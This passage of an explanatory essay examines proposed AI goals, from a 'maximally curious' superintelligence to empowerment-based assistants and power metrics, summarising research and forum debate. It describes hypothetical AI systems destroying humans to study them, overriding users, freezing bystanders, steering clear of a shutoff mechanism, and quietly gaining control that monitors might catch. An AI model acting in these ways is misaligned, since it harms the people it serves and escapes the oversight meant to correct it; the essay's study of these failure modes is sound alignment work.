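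Alexander writes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious machine might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and use the other half as a control group. Even if flourishing did interest it, it would lose interest once it had learned what there was to learn. Scientists have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then gone back to less pleasant experiments.

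Studying humans also doesn't require leaving their society intact. Alexander expects that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals because they were inconvenient, and learn the general principles of intelligent life from simulations that need few resources. It would then move on, perhaps taking the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* makes the same objection to truth as a goal, since happy, free people are not an efficient way to produce truths.

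Alexander also objects that nobody knows how to make a machine maximally curious in the intended sense. Training rewards behaviour that looks curious, and many different goals produce such behaviour. A machine that explores Mayan ruins and sends probes to Neptune's moons may have learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it could reach that goal by emptying the solar system, leaving nothing to be uncertain about. A machine curious only about things that already exist might forbid people to have children, because children would complicate what it is trying to understand. He suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have some extreme case that people would find very boring. Yudkowsky's encrypted streams are one such case.

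He would prefer an AI that follows orders. Musk could order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it started dissecting people, whereas a machine built to be curious above all else would have no reason to obey. By choosing curiosity, Musk would also still be choosing a goal for everyone, and he could not reverse that choice.

### What can be said for it

Alexander shares Musk's discomfort with locking one culture's present morality into a machine, and he calls understanding the universe an admirable goal as long as it isn't the whole plan. A forum post, *maximal curiousity is not useful*, points out that people mostly want truth because it helps them make predictions and achieve their other goals. That kind of curiosity is compatible with almost any goal, good or bad, so Musk's argument works only if the machine is curious for its own sake.

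Schmidhuber defended a similar prediction in an interview with The Hindu, *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017). He said that smarter machines would be very interested in humans until they understood life and civilisation. In the long run, he said, they would care much more about other AIs and move out into space, where there is a billion times more sunlight than on Earth. He said much the same on the Lex Fridman Podcast, comparing the machines to people who lose interest in things once they understand them.

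On this account, the machines' curiosity protects people only for a while, and after that people must rely on the machines having no use for the Earth. Schmidhuber compares humans with frogs, which people outsmart but have no wish to exterminate. In the same answer, he admits that humans have accidentally wiped out many species, including some they never knew existed.

Musk's argument is stronger if it starts from what a machine loses when it destroys something it doesn't yet understand. Even a perfect scan records people only as they were on one day, and people go on writing books and changing their minds. The machine may have no way of finding out what they would do next that is much quicker than letting them live. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram calls this property computational irreducibility. If human history is irreducible, a curious machine has a continuing reason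 to let it run, because it can't learn everything about the future by studying the past.

This reply weakens Alexander's claim that the machine would soon know all about human flourishing, but it doesn't rule out simulating the history on a computer, with any changes the machine might test. A machine rewarded for compression progress would also look for general patterns and ignore much of what makes history unpredictable, because the accidents of people's lives are as incompressible as static.

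### Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence

Irreducibility is also too common to single out humans. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram proposed the principle of computational equivalence, which holds that almost all processes that are not obviously simple perform computations of equivalent sophistication.

Wolfram's best-known evidence comes from cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. One of them, Rule 110, sets each cell's next colour from only its current colour and those of its two neighbours, so the whole rule fits in eight bits. Matthew Cook, who worked for Wolfram, proved that Rule 110 is universal, meaning that with the right starting pattern it can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can. Herrmann and Schmidhuber tested their theory on three systems, including Rule 110.

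The principle goes well beyond that proof. Nobody has shown that storms or turbulent rivers are universal in this sense, and Wolfram offers the principle as a broad hypothesis about nature. Even if it is true, it concerns what a system could compute from a suitable starting state, so a storm and a brain may be equally sophisticated and still do entirely different things. It also leaves some measures of complexity useful, since logical depth can still differ between two universal systems that have run for different lengths of time.

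Wolfram's view is a serious problem, however, for anyone who hopes a machine will value people because they are the most sophisticated things around. He takes seriously the saying that the weather has a mind of its own. If he is right, a machine that valued sophisticated computation for its own sake would find it as readily in a hurricane as in the town it is about to destroy, and would have no reason to save the town.

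## Empowerment: how it is computed and used to build assistants

Empowerment rates a situation by how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. Unlike logical depth, it is always measured for a particular agent. A hurricane may be as sophisticated a computation as the town it flattens, but it reduces the empowerment of the townspeople because they can do much less afterwards. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a drive that might serve any creature, whatever its particular needs. For example, more sugar lets a bacterium live longer, higher rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and more money lets a person do more things, so all three gain options.

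Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, and empowerment is an attempt to quantify this preference for being prepared. An agent that maximises its empowerment has no reason to leave a place as long as its actions there make a large difference, whereas curiosity would give it a reason to leave once there was nothing left to learn.

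### Counting the places an agent can reach

The capacity of a channel, such as a telephone line, is the most information it can carry when the sender uses it as well as possible. Klyubin and his colleagues treated the world as a channel, with an agent's actions as the input and its later state as the output:

E(s) = max I(A; S′), over all p(a).

Here s is the present state, A is an action or a sequence of actions fixed in advance, and S′ is the state that follows. The maximum is over every way of assigning probabilities to the actions. In the earlier example of a panel with four buttons that open four different doors, someone who always presses the same button transmits no information, but their empowerment is still 2 bits because they could press any of the four.

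If each action has exactly one outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Suppose an agent on a grid can step north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. In the open, it can be in any of five cells after one action, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so it can reach only three cells and its empowerment is 1.58 bits.

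| Position | One step | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| In the open | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 25 cells, 4.64 bits |
| Beside a long wall | 4 cells, 2 bits | 16 cells, 4 bits |
| In a corner | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 10 cells, 3.32 bits |

There are 125 sequences of three moves, but many end in the same cell. For example, going north and then east leads to the same place as going east and then north. In the 2005 experiments, Klyubin and his colleagues computed five-step empowerment for every cell of a ten-by-ten maze. It ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, corresponding to 11 reachable cells from the worst position and 46 from the best. Cells with high empowerment also tended to have a shorter average distance to the rest of the maze, although the calculation covered only five steps.

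In the original definition, S′ is what the agent's sensors register, so empowerment also depends on what the agent can perceive. Klyubin's team tested this by placing a box on an open grid. An agent that could push the box but not see it had the same empowerment in every cell. When the agent could also see the box, its empowerment was higher near the box, because routes ending in the same cell could leave the box in different places. An immovable box lowered empowerment nearby by blocking the agent's movement.

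An agent can cheat if its empowerment is defined over its sensors. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell notes that an agent in a text-based world could score nearly the maximum by using a command that repeats back whatever it types. Many later researchers therefore measure how actions affect the state of the world instead.

An agent acts on empowerment by calculating it for each state it could move to next, then moving to the state where it is highest. This gives the agent a reason to have options, but not necessarily to use them. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) give the example of an agent at the top of a cliff, which may prefer a spot from which it could jump but won't jump if the fall would break it or leave it with a long climb back.

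### Noise, horizon and the cost of computing it

Suppose the floor is icy. Each move works 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise the agent ends up in one of the other four cells, each with a 5 per cent chance. It can still reach all five cells, but its final position is now weaker evidence of which move it chose. Its empowerment in the open drops from 2.32 to 1.20 bits, less than in a corner with a dry floor. This noise also keeps the agent away from the cliff edge, where it might slip.

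Here the five moves are equally noisy, so the best probabilities are equal. When some actions have more distinctive outcomes than others, researchers find the best probabilities with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with equal probabilities. It then compares each action's outcomes with the average across all actions, shifts probability towards the actions whose outcomes differ most from that average, and repeats until the capacity estimate barely changes.

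The designer has to choose how many steps ahead the agent looks, and a horizon that is too short or too long can hide differences between positions. With a horizon of one step, an agent locked in a small room can have the same empowerment as an agent in an open field, as long as the walls are not right next to it. With a horizon of 100 steps, an agent in the ten-by-ten maze can reach all 100 cells from anywhere, so its empowerment is 6.64 bits everywhere and it has no reason to prefer one cell to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". Long horizons also require more computation. With five moves available at each step, there are almost ten million sequences of ten steps and about 95 trillion sequences of twenty.

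A robot arm can stop in infinitely many positions, so its empowerment can't be found by counting them, and without noise it would be infinite. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes a common approximation, which treats the effect of small changes in the controls as linear and adds sensor noise to keep empowerment finite. A procedure called water-filling then divides a limited amount of control effort among the directions in which the arm can move, giving more to those where effort has the largest effect relative to the noise. Controllers that maximise empowerment have kept simulated pendulums and a bicycle upright without being given that goal, since a fallen bicycle, for example, responds to very few of its rider's actions.

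These calculations fix the whole sequence of actions in advance, but people watch where they are going and correct their mistakes. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) prefer Philippe Capdepuy's later definition, which lets each action depend on what the agent has observed so far. On the icy floor, an agent that noticed a slip could correct for it with its next move. Salge and colleagues expected the difference between the two approaches to be small in most cases.

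### Effective empowerment

Channel capacity can include options that people will never find. Cannell points out that some sequence of characters, short enough for anyone to type today, would give whoever typed it control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Typing that sequence counts towards a person's capacity, although nobody could work out what the sequence is.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, avoid this by measuring what they call effective empowerment. They drop the maximum and compute the mutual information for the way the person actually behaves. Someone in the open part of the grid who only ever walks north or south, equally often, has an effective empowerment of 1 bit for the next step, compared with a capacity of 2.32. Over a longer period, the measure is the expected value of

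Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ),

where aₜ is the person's action at time t, sₜ is the state at that time, and s⁺ is a later state picked at random, with near ones more likely than distant ones. The discount γ, a number below 1, gives later terms less weight.

Effective empowerment is much easier to estimate, because it requires only a record of what people did and what happened afterwards. But it depends on their habits as well as their surroundings. A person who follows a completely fixed routine has an effective empowerment of zero, even if they are free to change that routine, and unlocking a door they never use does not increase it.

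Myers and colleagues also prove a connection with what people want. If the person has a reward function R and tends to choose better actions more often, then

average reward ≥ (e/β) √(effective empowerment),

where e is about 2.718 and β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. A robot that raises effective empowerment therefore raises a floor under the person's average reward. The proof assumes a long horizon, a world in which every state is reachable, and rewards spread evenly at random over all the states. The last assumption is the most doubtful, since it makes a person as likely to want any arrangement of their kitchen as any other, and most arrangements of a kitchen are a mess. The average is also taken over all those possible rewards, so the floor can rise while a particular person with a particular aim does worse.

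### From a robot's own power to a person's

An agent that maximises its own empowerment may not help the person it serves. To build an assistant, researchers apply the same formula to the person, so that the robot chooses actions that increase what the person's actions can achieve. If heavy boxes block a corridor, such a robot clears a path and lets the person decide where to go, so it doesn't have to guess the destination.

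Salge and Polani propose this as part of a replacement for Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which tell a robot not to harm people, to obey them and to protect itself, in that order of priority. A robot following Asimov's laws would have to understand words such as "harm", whose meaning lawyers still argue over. Salge and Polani use three channel capacities instead:

- Human empowerment, from the person's actions to the person's senses, takes the place of the first law. Injury and confinement lower it, as does a robot standing in the way.
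- Transfer empowerment, from the person's actions to the robot's sensors, partly takes the place of the second. The robot can raise it by staying near the person and responding predictably.
- The robot's own empowerment, from its actions to its sensors, takes the place of the third, since a broken robot can do nothing and scores zero.

In one of their simulations, a laser that is harmless to the robot blocks a person's way. When the person comes close enough to want to pass, the robot can raise the person's empowerment by standing in the beam. When the person is far away, blocking the laser makes no difference within the robot's short horizon, so the robot has no reason to. In another simulation, a safety system switches the robot off whenever a person comes near. The robot's own empowerment then gives it a reason to keep away from people. Transfer empowerment draws it back, because a person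 who can switch the robot off by stepping towards it has influence over it.

The three capacities have no built-in order, unlike Asimov's laws. In a computer game that used a weighted sum of similar measures, a companion character under attack first saved itself, because the human player had more health left, and then killed the two enemies threatening them both. With other weights it might have acted differently, so someone still has to decide how much the robot's survival matters compared with a person's. Salge and Polani do not claim to have given a complete account of ethical behaviour. They note that the robot must be able to recognise a person and know what that person can do and perceive. They also think the method best suits immediate dangers, since a robot with a short horizon would object to an environmental law that restricts people now to prevent damage later.

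### Cannell's case for empowerment as the goal

Cannell makes a much bigger claim, that a superintelligent AI would be safe without a detailed model of human values because "it simply needs to empower us". He starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar means, such as knowledge, wealth and staying alive. Theorems about power-seeking, which a later section covers, give this idea some support. If almost any long-term plan has the same early stages, an AI can help people through those stages without knowing their final goals. Cannell also thinks evolution gave people many of their values, including curiosity and the desire for status, because those values led to empowerment.

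Cannell next compares a selfish AI with an altruistic one. Any very capable AI will probably need a good model of the world, including itself and other people, and some way to estimate how much power each has. He concludes that the two AIs may differ only in whose empowerment they maximise. If so, most technical objections to an AI that empowers people would apply equally to one that empowers itself, which few people worried about AI regard as impossible.

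If this worked, it would answer Yudkowsky's argument that values need a long description, and it would also offer a reply to Goodhart's law. Cannell argues that the best plans for different goals become more similar as the planning horizon lengthens, so a proxy based on what those plans share should be unusually robust.

However, people's goals converge only in the means they require. Two people who want a million dollars, one to build a hospital and the other to buy a yacht, need the same help only until they have the money. Cannell partly concedes this in the comments, where he suggests using learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. Such an AI would still need a model of what people value. He also agrees that it is a fundamental problem to get an AI to apply the formula to the right people within a world model it has learned for itself. And he admits that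 selfish and altruistic AIs would behave alike at first, because both would begin by gaining power for themselves. It would therefore be hard to tell from the outside which kind a developer had built. The next section examines commenters' further objections, including that the AI would aim to have people save resources and never spend them.

### Two early assistants

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, were the first to test the idea with real people. Their assistant's reward is

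ordinary reward + c × (the person's empowerment),

where the ordinary reward covers things like avoiding collisions and c sets how much the person's empowerment counts. They first compared it with a robot that tries to infer the person's goal. A simulated person stood in the middle of a grid, hemmed in by four heavy blocks that only the robot could move. When the robot was choosing between two possible goals and one was correct, the person always got there, in 2.57 steps on average. When it treated every cell as a possible goal, the person succeeded only half the time, because the robot sometimes parked a block on the true goal and the person then waited beside it forever. The robot that maximised empowerment succeeded every time but needed 4.8 steps.

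Empowerment was too slow to compute for a system that learns while people use it, so the team replaced it with a rough proxy. The assistant simulates ten random sequences of actions and measures how widely the final positions vary. Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a video game where the player must land a spacecraft between two flags, with a software copilot that couldn't see the flags. They landed 17 per cent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with one whose reward included the proxy. The second copilot kept the craft slow and steady, which made it easier to steer. Both copilots also earned reward for successful landings, so the study did not test empowerment alone. When the researchers set c, the weight on the proxy, too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft that has landed can't go anywhere else and so has low empowerment.

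In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) built an assistant that increases the number of states another agent, the leader, can reach. When counting these states was impractical, they used the entropy of the leader's later states or, as a simpler estimate, the entropy of its next move. All these estimates use the leader's actual behaviour, so they are precursors of effective empowerment. In a deterministic world, the entropy of the later states equals the mutual information between the leader's actions and those states.

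The assistant learned to hold a door open so that the leader could reach an apple, though it had no information about the leader's goal. In a game of tag, three such assistants protected the leader from its pursuers better than assistants trained on the leader's reward, probably because the three received feedback at every step and not only when a pursuer caught the leader. But when the apple was in a dead end, an assistant with a short horizon blocked the entrance because a dead end offers few moves, a problem that a longer horizon fixed.

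### Learning to estimate effective empowerment

Myers and colleagues wanted a method that would work where random simulations are too crude. They train one model to identify, from a state and a person's action, which of a batch of later states followed. A second model does the same from the state alone. If the first model is much more accurate, the action must have mattered. The difference between the two models' scores estimates the action's effect, and the robot receives that difference as its reward.

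On the grid from the 2020 study, this robot matched AvE with two blocks, though it learned more slowly. With five or more blocks, it did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The team then ran tests in three kitchens from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. A program trained to imitate human players played the person's part. The table gives the average reward the pair earned.

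| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues | Inferring the person's reward | AvE | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method came first in every kitchen, but random moves did surprisingly well, and it beat them by between about a fifth and two fifths. In the coordination ring, the robot learned to wait until the person put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot, even though a second pot was nearly full. A cook trying only to finish dishes would probably have filled the second pot first, but this robot let the person decide which dish to make.

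The study used no real people. The method also requires the robot to observe the person's actions and learn by trial and error alongside them, which would be slow and sometimes risky outside a game. Changing one sign in the reward would produce a robot that reduces a person's influence, and Myers and colleagues warn that somebody could use this against political opponents.

### A coding assistant that stops at the decision

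*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies effective empowerment to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often write too much. The programmer accepts a long block, finds that one part rests on a wrong assumption, and spends time repairing it. The researchers wanted an assistant that writes the obvious part and stops where the programmer has a decision to make.

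The Empower method needs only finished programs, not user ratings. It cuts a program at a random point and uses a language model to measure how predictable the following text is. Each piece of text has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. Empower adds up the surprise piece by piece and keeps the longest continuation whose total stays below a threshold η. It then trains the assistant to write exactly that continuation and stop.

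Suppose a programmer has typed "for i in", the threshold is 4 bits, and the language model gives these probabilities for what comes next:

| Next piece of the program | Probability | Surprise in bits | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| range( | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| n | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| ): | 0.95 | 0.07 | 1.23 |
| new line and indent | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.24 |
| total | 0.10 | 3.32 | 4.56 |

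The assistant learns to finish the line, start the next one and leave "total" to the programmer, because the program could continue in many ways at that point.

Effective empowerment, the information that the programmer's next word carries about the future of the program, can't exceed the entropy of that word. Predictable text therefore has low effective empowerment, and the programmer loses little influence by letting the assistant write it. But a word can be hard to predict without affecting much. Programmers might call a variable "total", "result" or "s", and the program would do the same thing. Empower can stop at a choice like that as readily as at a choice of algorithm.

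In the first test, a larger language model stood in for the programmer on 554 competition problems. With a small Llama model as the assistant, Empower more than doubled the share of problems solved on the first attempt compared with the best alternative. The alternatives included assistants trained to write 10 or 20 tokens (short pieces of text) and stop. The training programs also came from a language model, so nobody had yet checked whether the method suited people.

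Then, in a double-blind study, eighteen people each worked on a Python problem for 15 minutes with Empower and for 15 minutes with an untrained version of the same model, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
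| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 people preferred Empower, which is unlikely to be chance. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, but that could easily be chance. People accepted a larger share of Empower's suggestions but saw far fewer of them, so each person accepted roughly 17 from Empower and 21 from the other assistant. They seem to have liked being interrupted less and having less to delete. The study didn't include an assistant trained simply to be brief, so it can't separate the benefit of stopping at decisions from the benefit of writing less.

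Both measures of success also depend on the person's goal, which empowerment does not take into account. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that high empowerment does not guarantee that a person can reach any of their goals.

### Measuring the empowerment of language models

The same tools can measure how much influence an AI agent has. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) uses effective empowerment to evaluate language models that browse the web or operate software. This method requires only a record of the agent's observations and actions, whereas standard tests require someone to write tasks and check whether the agent completed them.

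Text can describe one situation in many ways, so a program that counts states would treat "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as two different places. Song and colleagues' method, EELMA, first converts each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with the same meaning get similar lists. It then compares two models' scores, much as Myers and colleagues do. In small grid worlds and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, the researchers could calculate effective empowerment directly. EELMA ranked the states in nearly the same order as this direct calculation, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.94.

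Agents with higher effective empowerment tended to earn more reward, in these games and in realistic tests of web browsing and tool use. This is partly expected, since an agent stuck in a loop has little influence and doesn't finish its task. When the researchers added more boxes to the grid or more disks to the puzzle, rewards fell, and effective empowerment fell further below its theoretical maximum because the agents failed to use options that were still available.

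Song and colleagues suggest that a monitor could look for moments when an agent's actions have unusually high empowerment, because these are often turning points. This might help reveal an agent gaining control it doesn't need. Some designers go further and penalise an agent for increasing its own empowerment. But effective empowerment measures only the power an agent uses. If an agent obtained an administrator's password but never logged in with it, its effective empowerment would stay the same, even though its channel capacity would have increased.

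## Where maximising human empowerment goes against what people want

A commenter on Cannell's essay argued that people often want to commit themselves to something, even if they lose other options. Tourists who board a submarine, for example, can do very little until it surfaces, and protesters who have a friend tie them to a tree can do even less. An AI that maximised these people's empowerment would have a reason to stop them. As evidence, the commenter cited the Lunar Lander copilot from Du and colleagues, which hovered instead of landing when empowerment had too much weight.

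Cannell replied that the copilot worked well with a lower weight on empowerment, and that the game was too short to test the idea. On a real mission, a hovering craft would run out of fuel and crash, while a crew that landed safely could do other things for years, so a copilot that looked far enough ahead would land.

But finding the right weight depended on knowing that the players wanted to land. Du and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and kept 0.001, which led to the most successful landings. There is no comparable measure of success for tuning an assistant that helps with everything a person does. Even at the chosen weight, players' comments suggested that the copilot steadied the craft partly by reducing their control over the side thrusters.

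A longer horizon helps only with commitments that eventually bring more options. Training as a surgeon rules out other careers for years but may open up more options later. Someone who takes lifelong monastic vows never gets the lost options back, so a longer horizon only makes the vows look worse. The commenter doubted that any fixed horizon would work, because a short one leads to hovering and a long one to hoarding.

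Another commenter imagined someone who, after 500 years of climbing mountains and proving theorems, wants to die. Cannell accepted that an AI devoted only to this person's empowerment would never support this, and counted it in the AI's favour. He described a happy man who becomes suicidal because a cosmic ray gives him a brain tumour. Before the accident the man would have wanted others to prevent it, and afterwards he would probably accept a cure. The example is convincing for a wish caused by illness, but the person in the objection isn't ill, and a third commenter pointed out that several countries permit euthanasia. The objection also applies to much smaller sacrifices, because a machine that maximises empowerment has a reason to oppose any choice that leaves a person with less than the maximum.

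### Saving, spending and suffering

Money gives people options only until they spend it, so an AI that maximised their empowerment would favour saving over spending. One commenter suggested that, whatever people valued at the start, such an AI would try to persuade them to want power for its own sake, or alter them until they did.

Cannell answered that most spending exchanges one kind of power for another. An evening out with friends turns money into social ties, and the submarine trip provides knowledge and a good story. He agreed that some spending gives up future power for enjoyment now, such as buying an expensive meal to eat alone at home. For these cases, he suggested using learned human values and also making the AI discount the future as steeply as people do. But he warned against discounting too steeply, because different goals require the same plans only over long periods.

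A different commenter asked about an AI that first makes someone hungrier for power so that they will later be better at acquiring resources. Cannell thought that a superhuman AI would do better to earn the wealth for them itself. That removes one motive for changing the person, but the AI would still lose any wealth the person gave away, so it would have a reason to make them less generous. Cannell also expected the AI to preserve people's identities, because it has to measure the same person's empowerment over time. The commenter who had drawn the comparison with rivers replied that the AI would look for the most powerful being that still passed its test for being the same person.

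Cannell conceded that an AI that maximises human empowerment would keep people alive and wealthy but might not give enough weight to their suffering. Pain lowers a person's empowerment only when it limits what they can do. Someone with constant toothache who can still do everything they did before has the same empowerment as they would without it. But a general anaesthetic reduces a patient's empowerment to zero for a few hours, so an assistant with a short horizon would have a reason to object to it.

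People want fun as an end in itself, whatever the reason it evolved, as one commenter replied to Cannell. His view that fun and curiosity evolved because they led to empowerment therefore does little to resolve this conflict. The same commenter argued that the values furthest from empowerment determine what a future is like to live in, so an AI that left them out would leave out most of what matters.

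### What counts as a person's action

Another of Cannell's commenters imagines an AI that sits someone at a keyboard connected to a box, which encrypts whatever they type and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Each keystroke changes everything, so the typist's empowerment is enormous, but they have no idea which keys would lead to anything good. This objection resembles Yudkowsky's encrypted streams of ones. Effective empowerment doesn't avoid it, because even random typing would carry a great deal of information about what happened next.

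The AI also has to identify the person in its own model of the world. It might represent the person as a collection of atoms, as a mechanism that keeps oxygen and water in balance, or as a body together with its clothes and phone. Under each representation, different things count as the person's actions. If the phone's signals counted as its owner's actions, an AI could raise the owner's empowerment by connecting the phone to more machines, even if the owner never touched the phone.

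Cannell expected an AI built like a brain to model people much as people model one another. The commenter who had raised the problem came to see it as less serious, but still thought an AI trained in an unfamiliar environment might leave out things that people find natural.

Someone also has to decide whose empowerment counts. Cannell grants that an AI that empowered only a fixed set of people might try to end reproduction. Empowering anyone born later would not count towards its goal. An AI that empowered humanity as a whole would avoid this problem, but it would need a rule for adding up different people's empowerment, which Cannell leaves open.

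### Helping one person at another's expense

Most assistants built so far serve one person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies how such an assistant affects a bystander who shares the same space. In one example, a scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. This isn't meant to harm anyone, but other team members find it harder to organise their own work.

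To measure this harm, the researchers compare the trained assistant with one that acts at random:

bystander disempowerment = J(random assistant) − J(trained assistant).

J is the bystander's effective empowerment summed over an episode, with later steps counting slightly less. If the difference is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. In the experiments, a simulation tries each of the bystander's possible first moves, lets everyone move at random after that, and records the bystander's position after three steps, counting the first. The more the first move determines the final position, the higher the bystander's empowerment.

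Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about actions that raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's, compared with what the random assistant would achieve. Suppose the trained assistant takes at least five more such actions per episode than the random one, and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.4 bits. The bystander then loses at least 2 bits in total, and must end up worse off if everything else the assistant does differently restores at most 1.5 bits. The theorem is little more than arithmetic, and it doesn't predict how often an assistant will choose such actions.

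The researchers generated 400 layouts of a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each take the shortest route to a goal, earn a point on arrival, and then get a new goal somewhere else. Only the assistant can move the boxes that block their way. Each layout starts the user in a spot with few exits and boxes around it, so the user needs help.

The researchers tested four kinds of assistant on 100 layouts each. The first had a body on the grid and could only push boxes next to it, while the second could also pull them. The third had no body and could move any box. The fourth could also freeze the bystander for three steps. The researchers trained each kind both to maximise the user's empowerment and to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

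| Assistant's abilities | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Pushes and pulls adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Moves any box | 31% | 58% |
| Moves any box and can freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the two objectives could easily be chance in the first two rows, but are far too large for that in the last two. The most capable assistant did the least harm when it maximised empowerment and the most when it inferred goals. This counts in favour of empowerment, although the assistant still disempowered the bystander in more than a quarter of the layouts.

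Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant freezes the bystander because it treats the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. The other assistant has less reason to freeze the bystander, because its estimate of the user's empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random. If this is right, the good result depends partly on how the researchers estimated empowerment. Yang and colleagues also suggest that an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user, and so is less likely to get in the bystander's way.

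In the layouts with the most disempowerment, the assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One that could only push boxes moved them towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. It did this when maximising empowerment but not when inferring goals. An assistant that could also pull arranged the boxes to leave a narrow gap and stood in it, though not in every training run. Another kind of assistant froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

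In the remaining case, the assistant did harm by omission. The bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant, which could move any box, left that one in place because the user's goal never appeared there. The measure compares the assistant with a random one, which would sometimes have moved the box by accident, so it counts failing to free someone as disempowerment. That is reasonable if people are entitled to the assistant's help, but less so if they are only entitled not to be made worse off by its presence. The rates in the table might be quite different if the comparison were with having no assistant.

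An obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The researchers tried this on 110 other layouts, in which players had to fetch a key before entering the goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned less.

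This test counted the two people equally, but the theory of empowerment doesn't determine how much a stranger should count compared with the assistant's owner. The assistant also has to know what every bystander can do. In all these experiments, the bystander didn't change how it moved however often the assistant blocked it, whereas a real person might complain or move the boxes.

### Power as the ability to reach goals

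Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the independent researcher Ram Potham have designed an objective that covers everyone a robot affects and also deals with the encrypting box. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a person's power by how many goals they could reach if they wanted to. A goal is any set of states of the world that someone might desire. The robot doesn't try to work out which goal a person actually has. It considers a wide range of possible goals and estimates, for each goal g, the chance V(g) that a person who wanted g would bring it about. The person's power is then

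W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ,

where the sum covers all the possible goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting ζ to 2, which makes reliable options count for more than chancy ones.

When estimating V(g), the robot assumes that people act partly from habit, sometimes choose badly, and have limited information about what others will do. Suppose a panel has eight buttons, each leading to a different outcome, and each outcome is a possible goal.

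| Panel | Chance of reaching each goal | Empowerment | Power, W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons with labels | 1 | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Buttons without labels | 1/8 | 3 bits | −3 bits |
| Every button leads to the same outcome | 1 for that outcome, 0 for the others | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Someone facing the unlabelled buttons can only guess which one to press, so they have less power than if the buttons all did the same thing. The encrypting box is in effect an unlabelled panel with a vast number of buttons, so it would score far below zero. A robot that maximised W would instead have a reason to label the buttons.

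The objective favours people who have the least power. In the simplest version, the robot divides one by each person's effective number of goals, 2^W, and tries to minimise the sum of the results. If two people have four goals each, the sum is 0.5. If one has a thousand and the other has one, the sum is 1.001, so the robot would prefer the equal arrangement. Bystanders count as much as users, which removes the bias in the grid experiments, but it is unclear whether anyone would buy a robot that gave them no more weight than a stranger.

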